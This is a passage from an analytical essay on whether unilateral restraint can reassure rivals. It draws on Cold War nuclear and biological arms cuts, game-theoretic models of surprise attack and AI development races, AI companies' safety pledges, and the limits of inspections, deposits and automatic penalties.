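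Corin cites an estimate that the American stock fell by 77%, from 7,165 in 1991 to 1,670 in 2001. The Soviet stock was between 15,000 and 21,700, and Russia had 3,590 left in 2001, a fall of 76 to 83%. These cuts are close to the 80% in the example above. But each country also kept thousands of long-range nuclear weapons that could destroy the other, so the total harm either could do fell by much less.

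The initiatives included no inspections or exchange of data, so neither side could check the other's cuts, and there was no agreed starting figure. The United States, for example, promised to eliminate all its Lance missile warheads, which were thought to number 850. Documents released later showed that it had dismantled 1,170 by 1997.

### Fear of losing control of Soviet warheads

That September, Bush worried more about the Soviets losing control of their nuclear weapons than about an attack by Gorbachev. During the August coup, American intelligence had noticed anomalies in the Soviet missile forces. Officials did not know who had controlled the arsenal then, or who would control it if the Soviet Union broke up. Tactical weapons seemed the easiest to steal or seize.

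Bush asked for proposals in early September and announced cuts about three weeks later. He was trying to reduce q, used earlier in discussing factions for the chance that someone other than the leader would use the weapons. The American cuts allowed Gorbachev to gather Soviet warheads in safer places without seeming to disarm alone.

Fear explains the timing and scale of the American offer better than it explains the choice of weapons. Before the coup, a study for General Colin Powell, Crowe's successor as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had recommended eliminating nuclear artillery, which was expensive, troublesome and largely obsolete. Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, had wanted to remove nuclear cruise missiles from ships since the mid-1980s. After the coup, Bush went further than either proposal.

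Corin adds that many of the fears turned out to be exaggerated. The Soviet military had the same worries, and by early 1991 it had already moved tactical weapons to Russia from every republic except Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus.

The initiatives are weak evidence that unilateral cuts can win over a hostile rival, because both governments wanted the same warheads under guard and relations between them were already good. Sceptics argue that the two countries would have made these cuts anyway. Alexei Arbatov, a member of the Russian parliament, said in 1999 that these Russian weapons would have become obsolete and been dismantled without any promise. Even if they are right, the initiatives may have sped up the withdrawals, which mattered because the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991.

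### Did Russia keep its promises?

In 2000, Russia said that it had fully carried out its initiatives. The American government disagrees. In *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, DiNanno (2026), the State Department's senior arms control official, told the Conference on Disarmament that Russia had failed to remove or destroy its shorter-range systems and had instead modernised and expanded them.

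American figures do not support the broadest version of that charge. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates, with limited confidence, that Russia had about 1,794 non-strategic warheads in March 2026. The American military estimated "up to 2,000" that month, far below any estimate for 1991. Five years earlier, it had predicted a significant increase, which has not happened so far. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* quotes a 2026 State Department report that also found no sign of a large increase.

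The narrower charge, that Russia rebuilt a type of weapon it had promised to give up, is stronger. Gorbachev promised to destroy all the warheads for land-based tactical missiles, but Russia now has the Iskander, a short-range missile that can carry a nuclear warhead. Russia still appears to have kept most of the reduction. Without inspections, outsiders can't say exactly when it broke the promise or how many warheads are involved.

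Other parts of the initiatives have proved reversible. Russia has moved tactical nuclear weapons into Belarus, according to a report cited in the Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026). In August 2026, the Arms Control Association (2026) reported that the Pentagon was planning to give tactical nuclear weapons a larger role. But rebuilding the old American force would take more than a change of plans, because the number of American naval units certified to handle nuclear weapons fell from 200 to 38 between 1991 and 2001.

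### Nixon gives up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons entirely. He added toxins the following February. The decision came just as the American programme was achieving results after 25 years of work, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. Over the next three years, the United States destroyed its whole stockpile but continued research on defences.

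In 1972, the Soviet Union signed an international convention banning biological weapons. It included no routine inspections. Soon afterwards, the Soviet government greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, hiding much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

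Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed Nixon's announcement was a trick and that the Americans had just hidden their programme better. His account is useful evidence of what people inside the Soviet programme believed, but he joined it only in 1975, so he could not say from experience what the Soviet leadership had thought when it decided to expand the programme.

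American intelligence may have encouraged the suspicion. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, reported in 2000 that the FBI had used double agents to make Moscow believe that the United States was secretly continuing its biological weapons work. If the deception reached Soviet leaders, it gave them a specific reason to doubt Nixon's word, but how much it influenced them is unknown.

Soviet leaders also had reasons to expand the programme even if they believed Nixon. In the early 1970s, leading scientists told them that the country was falling behind in molecular biology, and promising new weapons was a good way to get money for research. Believing that the Americans were cheating also suited the people whose jobs depended on the programme. Alibek toured former American weapons sites in December 1991 and concluded that the United States had stopped. He recalled that his superiors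 still wanted a report saying it had not.

The evidence therefore suggests that many Soviet officials really did not believe Nixon, but it does not show that their disbelief caused the expansion. A government that trusted Nixon could also have expanded, to gain a weapon that its rival no longer had.

### What nuclear weapons made cheap to renounce

Nixon could give up biological weapons with little military loss because they were slow and unpredictable, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter attacks. His speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying that the country would respond to a germ attack with nuclear weapons. The United States also had an interest in discouraging poorer countries from acquiring a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

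An aggressive United States would have had the same reasons to give them up, so Moscow could have believed the announcement and still learned little about American intentions. The decision also didn't make the Soviet Union much safer, because American nuclear weapons could still destroy it.

| | Soviet cuts in Europe | Presidential Nuclear Initiatives | American biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
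| Share removed | About 10% of all troops and a fifth of the Warsaw Pact's tanks in Europe | About three quarters or more of each side's tactical warheads by 2001 | The whole stockpile |
| Visibility | High, because satellites and reporters could watch tanks leave | Low, because nobody could count the other side's warheads | Mixed, because outsiders could see closed plants but not rule out secret ones |
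| Reversibility | Fairly easy until Soviet forces lost their bases in Eastern Europe | Easy for stored warheads, much slower for destroyed ones | Possible within a few years, because the knowledge remained |
| What remained | A larger army than NATO's in Europe, and the nuclear arsenal | Aircraft bombs, stored warheads and long-range nuclear weapons | Defensive research and the nuclear arsenal |

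Nixon gave up the largest share of a weapon, but Gorbachev's much smaller cut probably did more to reassure the other side. It reduced a specific danger that worried NATO, and NATO could watch the cut happen. The nuclear initiatives fall between the two. They removed many weapons that a faction could have seized, but each side had to take the other's word for how many it had destroyed.

Each side could also risk being wrong, because it could still retaliate with its own nuclear weapons. A rival facing a decisive option would not have that protection. It would need to know that the sender had kept too little to win and could not quickly rebuild what it had given up. This is hardest to establish for a weapon like anthrax, which a small hidden laboratory can produce.

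## Restraint toward a rival that remains unrestricted

A rival may accept that the sender has given something up and still refuse to slow down, depending on why it was racing. A rival of the restrained type races only out of fear, while the aggressive type races for gain.

| | B believes A's signal | B does not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| **B races from fear** | B slows down, because it has lost its reason to race | B keeps racing, and may suspect a trap |
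| **B races for gain** | B keeps racing, and may speed up because winning looks easier | B keeps racing for its own reasons |

B's belief that A will hold back helps A in only one of these cases, and it can do harm when B is seeking gain. Suppose a crash programme would cost B 1.2 and bring it 2 if A held back, but nothing if A raced too. B will start the programme only if it thinks the chance that A will hold back is above 0.6. At 0.5, B would not start, but a convincing signal of restraint from A would change its decision.

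A has to choose without knowing which kind of rival it faces. Suppose A gets 2 if both sides stop, 0 if both race, and −10 if it stops while B acquires a decisive option. Stopping is worthwhile only if the chance that B will stop too is above 10/12, or about 83%. If A thinks there is a 20% chance that B is seeking gain, no signal can make stopping worthwhile, because the chance that B stops is at most 80% even if B would fully believe the signal.

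### More than one rival

Restraint that reassures one rival may expose a state to another. Suppose state A faces B, which is fearful, and C, which seeks gain. If A moves its tanks from B's border to C's, it reassures B without tempting C. But if A's weapon can reach any country, A cannot easily give it up towards B while keeping it against C.

Schelling (1980) pointed out that two states have less reason to relax their alert systems towards each other if a third might attack either of them. They can still gain something by doing so. Two armed watchmen patrolling the same dark building would both be safer if they agreed to be a little slower to shoot, even though either might meet a burglar.

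The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles did not bind China, which built many missiles of the banned ranges. American officials cited those missiles, as well as Russian cheating, when the United States left the treaty.

Restraint also becomes riskier for A as the number of rivals grows. If each rival independently has a 90% chance of not exploiting A's restraint, the chance that none of five rivals exploits it is about 59%.

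### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Fear can lead to war even when both sides would prefer peace to a successful attack. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) examines whether this can happen between rational players. In its example, a householder goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

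In Schelling's model, peace is worth 1 to each side and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. A surprise attack gives the attacker h and the victim −h. Each side has some probability, P, of attacking when it has no good reason to, perhaps through error or because it secretly prefers war. Both sides know these probabilities.

If A holds back, it gets 1 with probability 1 − P and −h with probability P. If it attacks, it gets h with probability 1 − P and 0 otherwise. It therefore holds back when

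(1 − P) − Ph > (1 − P)h

which simplifies to P < 1 − h. If h is 0.5, A can live with a risk of almost 50%. If h is 0.9, it can accept less than 10%. A decisive option raises h, so it makes even small doubts dangerous.

In this model, the two sides' fears don't gradually feed on each other, although Schelling had suspected they would. If both probabilities are below the limit, each side knows the other has no reason to strike first, and the only danger left is the original P. If either is above the limit, the other side attacks in self-defence. Its opponent can foresee that, so both are certain to attack.

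A gradual spiral appears once warning systems make mistakes. A government that thinks an attack has become more likely will demand less evidence before it retaliates. This makes it less likely to miss a real attack but more likely to retaliate against a false alarm. Its rival then has more reason to fear an attack caused by a false alarm, and becomes quicker to respond as well. Both would be safer if they agreed to respond more slowly, but neither can see the other's emergency orders to its officers.

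Schelling therefore favoured changes that a rival could see. A state may gain by visibly reducing its own ability to attack by surprise, or by paying to improve its enemy's warning system. He compared this to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they can't do business.

A small extension of the model shows when such a step works on a rival that gives up nothing. Let Q<sub>A</sub> and Q<sub>B</sub> be the chances that a surprise attack by A or B succeeds, and suppose a failed one leaves both sides with 0. B then holds back if

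(1 − P)(1 − Q<sub>B</sub>h) > P × Q<sub>A</sub>h

The right-hand side is B's fear of A. The left-hand side is what B would lose by breaking the peace.

Suppose h is 0.8, P is 0.3 for both sides, and every surprise attack succeeds. The left-hand side is 0.14 and the right-hand side is 0.24, so both attack. If A halves its own chance of success, B's fear falls to 0.12, which is below 0.14, so B holds back. A also has less to gain from attacking, so it holds back too. B's weapon is as dangerous as before, and each side still has a 30% chance of attacking without good reason, but neither now attacks out of fear.

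If B values a successful attack at 1.2, more than it values peace, the left-hand side becomes −0.14, and B attacks even if A entirely gives up its ability to surprise B. A can remove B's fear by disarming, but it needs better defences or some limit on B's weapon to remove B's temptation.

### Fear and exploitation in the laboratory

Experimenters can study fear on its own by making attacks unprofitable. In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) had pairs of players build up earnings over many rounds. In any round, a player could "deactivate" the other without gaining any money. The deactivated player lost everything earned so far, earned much less afterwards and could not strike back.

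Even so, up to 80% of players struck, according to a later paper by Abbink and two other economists. Abbink and de Haan compared four versions of the game and found no sign of pure nastiness but a strong fear of it. Many players therefore ruined each other with little motive except fear. Mutual trust made players considerably less hostile.

The later paper, *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019), added an arms race. It recruited 228 students at Monash University in Australia and kept them in the same pairs for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12, a player earned between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 from a lottery and could buy one "rocket" for AU$1. A player with more rockets could pay AU$1.50 to wipe out the other's past earnings and 90% of the other's future ones. A strike ruined both players if they had equal numbers of rockets, and only the striker if the striker had fewer. Players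 who cared only about money, and knew that the other did too, would have bought no rockets and never struck.

| Version of the game | Pairs | Pairs in which someone struck | Average spent on rockets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players see each other's rockets | 29 | 13 (45%) | AU$7.22 |
| Players can't see each other's rockets | 29 | 3 (10%) | AU$7.60 |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 30 | 21 (70%) | AU$2.43 |
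| One starts ahead, and the pair can share AU$7 each round | 26 | 7 (27%) | AU$3.27 |

In the first version, one player got ahead in 17 pairs, and the leader struck in 13 of them, usually at once. In the other 12 pairs, both players bought a rocket in every round and nobody struck. Skipping a purchase while the other player kept buying was therefore very dangerous.

The version with a head start comes closest to unilateral restraint towards an unrestricted rival. In four pairs, the player who began ahead neither struck nor bought a rocket in the first round, and the other player overtook them and eventually struck. In two more pairs, the player who began behind also took the lead but never struck. These pairs are too few to show how often restraint fails, but they show that it can fail even when the rival has nothing to gain. Seven of the nine peaceful pairs kept a gap of at least one and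 a half rockets, which the player behind could not close in a single round, so the leader could hold back without immediately losing the lead.

Most players seem to have bought rockets out of fear. Among buyers in the first two versions, 82% said they wanted protection and under 5% said they wanted to strike. But fear can't explain three of the 13 strikes in the first version, which came in the last round, when the striker was ahead and had nothing left to protect against.

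Hiding the rockets prevented most strikes because a player who struck might turn out to be weaker. All three strikes in that version ruined both players, and one of the players who struck later called the strike a mistake. Secrecy would offer much less protection against a decisive option that worked regardless of what the victim held.

The opportunity to share money also cut the strike rate, from 70% to 27%. It gave both players something to lose by striking.

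When players can profit from domination, a promise not to retaliate may make matters worse. In *The effectiveness of pacifist strategies in bargaining games* (Shure, Meeker and Hansford, 1965), players shared a communication channel with a partner. Each player could earn more by dominating the channel, and could force the partner off it with an electric shock. The partner, controlled by the experimenters, asked for a fair turn, refused to use shocks and let the player know it would not retaliate.

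Most players who had planned to dominate continued to do so. Shure and colleagues concluded that pacifist tactics may invite exploitation even from people who did not begin with that intention. The announcement removed any fear of the partner, but these players had not been aggressive out of fear, and they now knew that exploitation was safe. Osgood's GRIT strategy avoids this problem by calling for retaliation when a rival takes advantage.

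Exploitation is not inevitable, however. In *The Effectiveness of a Pacifist Strategy in Conflict Resolution*, Reychler (1979) tested eight conditions that might affect how people treat a pacifist, which together explained more than half of the opponents' behaviour. The pacifist strategy tended to work best when the human distance between the two players was small. It may therefore work less well between governments that deal with each other through satellites and intelligence reports.

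### How careful can the leader of a race be?

In a technology race, a careless winner may harm everyone, including itself. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled such a race between teams trying to build the first powerful AI. They note that the model also fits other technologies where finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety precautions, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

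Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The runner-up can win by cutting its precautions to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's level, and its expected payoff is then about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). It has no reason to overtake as long as

s ≤ Δ/e

So a leader that wants to stay in front can be only as careful as its lead allows. If e is 0.5, a lead of 0.5 allows full precautions, but a lead of 0.3 allows precautions of only 0.6, which leaves a 40% risk of disaster. If e is 1, a lead of 0.3 leaves a 70% risk.

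If the leader irreversibly commits to full precautions with a lead of 0.3 and e at 0.5, the runner-up wins with precautions just below 0.7. The risk of disaster falls from 40% to about 30%, but the leader's expected payoff falls from 0.6 to 0.35. With a lead of 0.4, the leader could have won while running a 20% risk, but if it insists on full precautions, it loses to a rival that runs a 40% risk. In this model, unilateral caution can make everyone safer when the race is close, though it lowers the leader's payoff, but it can raise the risk of disaster when the leader could have been fairly careful and still won.

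The risk also depends on what teams know about their rivals' positions. The table below gives the probability of disaster, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's speed. A high μ therefore means that capability matters more than risk-taking.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | μ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
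|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, the race is always safest when teams don't know where they stand. A team in that position can't tell whether cutting its precautions will change the result, and cutting them adds risk in every case where it would have won anyway. When teams know the exact gap between them, they act recklessly in a close race. The practical lesson is less clear, because no team in the model tries to work out another's intentions. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can also get in the way of building trust.

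*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result. In its model, the fear of coming second leads players to deploy as if there were no risk, however large the catastrophe, because the prospect of a shared disaster does little to deter a player that expects its rival to cause one anyway.

By contrast, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the assumption that rivals will race whatever one does. Supporters of racing towards artificial general intelligence treat the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, but the paper argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. This argument is persuasive to the extent that the opponents are fearful, but it gives no reason to expect restraint from an opponent that wants to dominate.

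### The hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1950

After the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949, several American physicists and politicians called for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which might be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The Atomic Energy Commission consulted its General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists and engineers chaired by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. In late October, all eight members present advised against the programme.

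Six of them, including Oppenheimer, thought the United States should never build the weapon. They wrote that by holding back, the country could provide "by example some limitations on the totality of war". The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought the United States could probably detect a Soviet test without inspectors.

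Neither group relied on Soviet goodwill. The six argued that an American hydrogen bomb would not deter the Soviet Union from building one. Like Fermi and Rabi, they also argued that the United States could answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb with its large stock of atomic bombs, so the Soviet weapon would not be decisive.

Their opponents doubted that setting an example would impress Stalin. Commissioner Lewis Strauss told President Truman that moral arguments were unlikely to dissuade a government of atheists. The Joint Chiefs of Staff said it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not. According to an aide, Secretary of State Dean Acheson asked how anyone could persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm by example. On 31 January 1950, Truman asked his advisers whether the Soviets could build the bomb, and when they said yes, he ordered the work to go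 ahead.

Andrei Sakharov, who began working on the Soviet hydrogen bomb in 1948, later supported the sceptics. In his *Memoirs* (1990), he wrote that Stalin and his police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, already understood what the weapon could do and that nothing would have stopped them from developing it. They would have seen an American halt either as "a cunning, deceitful maneuver" or as a sign of stupidity or weakness. In either case they would have pressed on, to avoid a trap or to exploit a mistake.

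Sakharov knew the Soviet programme from working on it, and its early start supports his judgement. But he was a 28-year-old physicist when Truman made his decision, he took no part in Stalin's decision, and he was writing decades later. His judgement also covers only Stalin, who died in March 1953, before the Soviet Union had tested any hydrogen weapon.

Even if Sakharov was right, restraint might have done the United States little harm. Herbert York, a physicist who had run an American weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the country could have waited for a Soviet test and then caught up without serious danger. The United States tested a hydrogen device of about 10 megatons in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a much smaller, partly thermonuclear bomb in August 1953, but did not test a true two-stage hydrogen bomb until November 1955. At the end of 1953, the United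 States had more than 1,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had about 120.

York had to assume that the Soviet programme would have moved no faster without an American one to compete with, and that American scientists could have started quickly after years of holding back. Both assumptions are plausible, but nobody can test them. The evidence casts doubt on the idea that Stalin would have copied American restraint, and also on the idea that waiting a few years would have been disastrous. It doesn't show whether an American offer might have led to an agreement with the leaders who followed Stalin.

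### Pledges by AI developers

Companies that build advanced AI also have to decide whether to hold back while their rivals continue. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a study by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies the theory of costly signals to these companies. One of its examples is Anthropic, which delayed releasing its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a comparable product. By waiting, Anthropic gave up the advantage of being early, whatever its competitors did next.

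More recent pledges depend on competitors' behaviour. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

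Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, promised to pause training if the company's safeguards could not keep up with its models. By October 2024, the policy allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. In a February 2026 revision, Anthropic dropped the general promise to pause on its own and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

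A conditional pledge is safer to make, but rivals learn less from it. Suppose a restrained developer would lose 4 by pausing and an aggressive one would lose 10, and either would gain 5 from a reputation for restraint. Only the restrained developer would make an unconditional pledge to pause. If the pledge applies only when all rivals pause too, and both developers put the chance of that at 20%, their expected losses fall to 0.8 and 2. Both will then make the pledge, so rivals can't use it to tell which type a developer is.

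A conditional promise of restraint can still influence a fearful rival, which learns that others may match its restraint, without letting a gain-seeking rival advance unopposed. This works only if the rival can predict when the promise will apply. Under OpenAI's clause, however, OpenAI itself judges whether a competitor's safeguards are comparable.

A law could impose the same condition on every company it covers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the leading companies and government power to block risky training. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

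The charge is most plausible for assessments and testing, which a large company can afford more easily than a small competitor can. It is less plausible for the waiting period, which would mainly slow companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. But a company gives up much less by proposing a law than by obeying one, so Amodei's support for the wait is weaker evidence of restraint than if Anthropic already followed it voluntarily. An American law might do little to slow developers in China, so it would not remove American companies' fear of falling behind them.

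## Ways to make restraint binding or checkable

Inspectors, deposits and locks can partly replace trust, but they require the sender to give others something, such as access to its bases, valuable property or some control over its weapons. A sender with a decisive option may be able to take these things back, and a restrained sender may fear what others will do with them in the meantime.

### Inspections that reveal too much

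Under an inspection agreement, A gives inspectors access to its territory. If they find a violation, B can rearm, restore sanctions or attack. A can try to evade the agreement by hiding the forbidden work, or by expelling the inspectors and finishing the work before B can respond.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that fear of cheating can't by itself explain why so few agreements exist, because A could always open enough sites for B to detect cheating. But inspectors also see other things, so a visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may show B how to destroy the base.

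Suppose keeping the agreement is worth 10 to A. In any month, A could spend 1 on secret work with a 20% chance of producing a weapon, which would leave A 40 better off than if B caught it. Cheating therefore brings 0.2 × 40 − 1 = 7 on average. But A loses the 10 if the weapon appears or if inspectors find the work first. If inspectors would find unfinished work with probability d, A keeps its word when

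(0.2 + 0.8d) × 10 ≥ 7

So d must be at least 62.5%. If the weapon would leave A 50 better off, d must be at least 87.5%.

Now suppose that once d passes 70%, inspectors learn so much about A's defences that B would rather attack than keep the agreement. The two sides can then agree to ban the first weapon but not the second, more valuable one. Coe and Vaynman's general condition is that the least openness that deters cheating must not exceed the most openness that is safe for the inspected side.

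They also show that if inspections revealed violations and no other information, some agreement would always be possible, even about a weapon that would shift power decisively. B would learn of any cheating at once and could respond as it would have without an agreement. Until then, both sides would save the cost of an arms race. This result assumes A can make only modest progress before B reacts. It is of little help if A's weapon already works, because inspectors can report that the weapon exists but can't stop A from using it.

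### Battleships, aircraft and Saddam's palaces

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships by treaty without any inspections. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, so spies and newspapers could keep count. Aircraft were harder to monitor, because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. The powers never agreed on limits for air and land forces, which would have required inspections. Britain opposed such inspections. They would have revealed how low its stocks of war material were, and France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

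Iraq is a more disputed case. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors had the right to go anywhere in the country. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed the most intrusive visits because they endangered his life. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with plotters. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, so inspectors couldn't investigate the concealment without learning how he was protected. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

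Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this danger Iraq would have accepted full inspections and avoided the 2003 war. The claim about the war is doubtful. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, writes that Iraq cooperated extensively in 2002 and 2003, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) thoroughly documented that Iraq had no nuclear programme. According to Kelley, the American government kept pressing the inspectors to say that some issues remained unsettled. He was an inspector and is defending his colleagues' work, but an American survey after the invasion confirmed nearly all their nuclear findings. The danger to Saddam can explain much of the obstruction in the 1990s, but by 2003 good evidence of restraint was not enough to prevent a war.

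### The inspectors at Votkinsk

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiators can limit what inspectors learn. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place. It then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself, because they would have let Soviet inspectors into its most secret factories.

The final treaty let each country station up to 30 inspectors outside the gates of one of the other's missile plants. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet plant, at Votkinsk, was still assembling the SS-25, a permitted missile that looked much like the banned SS-20. Coe and Vaynman describe a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving the plant was banned without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

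Inspectors could also visit other listed sites at short notice. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives the limits as 20 visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. Both sides had destroyed their last declared missiles by May 1991, and the inspections ended in 2001.

Better procedures only partly explain this success. Soviet leaders had also concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, so letting inspectors in would embarrass the army without weakening the country.

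American officials knew that the system had gaps and that the Soviet Union could hide some violations. Even if inspectors had stayed at Votkinsk, they would probably have missed the 9M729, the missile over which the United States later left the treaty, because a different company developed it. Both countries could accept such gaps because they kept other nuclear weapons. An article in War on the Rocks about checking AI agreements points out that a race for a lasting monopoly may offer no comparable basis for restraint.

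A neutral inspector could help by telling B only whether A was complying. A would have to trust the inspector to keep A's other secrets, and B would have to trust the inspector to report violations. Machines could do part of this job. From 1996 to 2002, Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked on "information barriers", devices that would let inspectors check nuclear material without seeing secret weapon designs. They declared the project a success but never put the devices into use. New sensors will not necessarily make agreement easier, because the same information can help a state gain a military advantage, as *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns.

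### Why is it so hard to prove that nothing is hidden?

South Africa secretly dismantled its seven nuclear devices by 1991, disclosed them in March 1993 and invited the IAEA to check the dismantlement. Kelley, who investigated the weapons, reports that that work took about 30 person-days in the field and that the scope of the dismantlement was clear within six months.

Accounting for all the nuclear material took much longer. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* explains that in 1992, before the disclosure, the IAEA found apparent discrepancies in the uranium figures for two enrichment plants. By September 1993, it could match the pilot plant's output of highly enriched uranium to South Africa's declaration, but it was still checking the low-enriched uranium. It did not formally conclude until 2010 that all the country's nuclear material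 was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for.

Some of that delay came from bookkeeping, such as measuring the uranium in drums of waste, rather than from fear that the programme would return. But South Africa had destroyed most of its records along with the weapons, which made its restraint harder to prove. Kelley's first lesson is that states should not destroy evidence before inspectors can study it.

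Inspectors can watch someone dismantle a known weapon, but to show that no hidden programme exists, they have to search. The more likely a search is to find a programme if one exists, the more convincing it is when it finds nothing. Suppose B thinks there is a 30% chance that A has a hidden programme. If inspectors would find such a programme half the time, an empty search lowers B's estimate only to about 18%. To bring it below 10%, B needs a search that would succeed about three quarters of the time. Repeating the search adds little if the inspectors keep looking in the wrong places.

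Inspectors may also be looking for the wrong things. A company in Malaysia made centrifuge parts for Libya's nuclear programme, and the IAEA missed them because its system tracked nuclear material and the parts were ordinary metal. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) notes that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states don't want to limit valuable civilian uses. Inspectors may therefore have to search much of an ordinary economy.

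### Deposits and automatic penalties

An escrow is a deposit of the kind described earlier, held by a third party. A may be tempted to break its promise long after handing over the deposit, so the deposit must still be worth at least as much to A as the prize is at that time.

Suppose dominance is worth 100 to A. A deposit of 120 is large enough if A continues to value it fully and cannot seize it back. If A becomes so rich that the deposit is worth only half as much to it, A would have to hand over at least 200 at today's value. If A also has a 50% chance of seizing the deposit back, the minimum rises to 400.

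Patell and Guest discuss these problems and add another: if A gets its deposit back on a fixed date, it can wait until then and attack the next day. They suggest that the United States could keep many AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. Remote use would reduce its need to take the chips back, and the host country could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. To recover the chips by force, the United States would have to strike the host and its own rival at the same time.

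However, the chips would have to remain valuable, and newer ones may soon outclass them. A could also build more at home. Patell and Guest suggest using historical artefacts, which powerful AI would not make more abundant, but a government seems unlikely to give up dominance to save them. Even if A showed restraint, the host could threaten to destroy the deposit for other reasons.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included an automatic penalty without a deposit. If any participant notified the United Nations Security Council that another was seriously failing to comply, the old UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia could not use its veto to protect Iran, because vetoing that resolution would also bring the sanctions back.

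Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month. Their return was automatic, but governments still had to enforce them, and Russia and China refused to recognise them. The procedure also penalised only Iran. The United States faced no automatic penalty when it left the agreement in 2018, and a state with a decisive option is more likely to be in the United States' position than in Iran's.

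Patell and Guest consider automating punishment. For example, a device could cut the power to important American military data centres if it detected an American first strike. An aggressive government could try to block the signal or build other data centres outside the system. A rival could try to set off the device with false evidence. An override would protect against false alarms, but the aggressive government could use it too.

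### Weapons that can't strike first

If A could make its weapon useless for a first strike, B would not have to rely on penalties. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", the engineer Eric Drexler's idea for weapons that work only in defence. A would keep the weapons but give up some control over when they fire.

B would need to know that the restriction was real, that A could not remove it and that A had no large stock of unrestricted weapons. The shield would also have to identify attacks correctly, even if A faked an attack on itself to unlock its weapons or B hid a real one to keep them locked.

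Limits on range or location are simpler, because a missile's sensors can detect where it is more easily than who started a war. Patell and Guest give the example of an American long-range missile that disables itself on entering a rival's airspace. But the United States couldn't use such a missile to retaliate against that rival either. A state that relies on retaliation for its safety could therefore accept this limit only on weapons it didn't need for retaliation.

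### Limits on AI systems and chips

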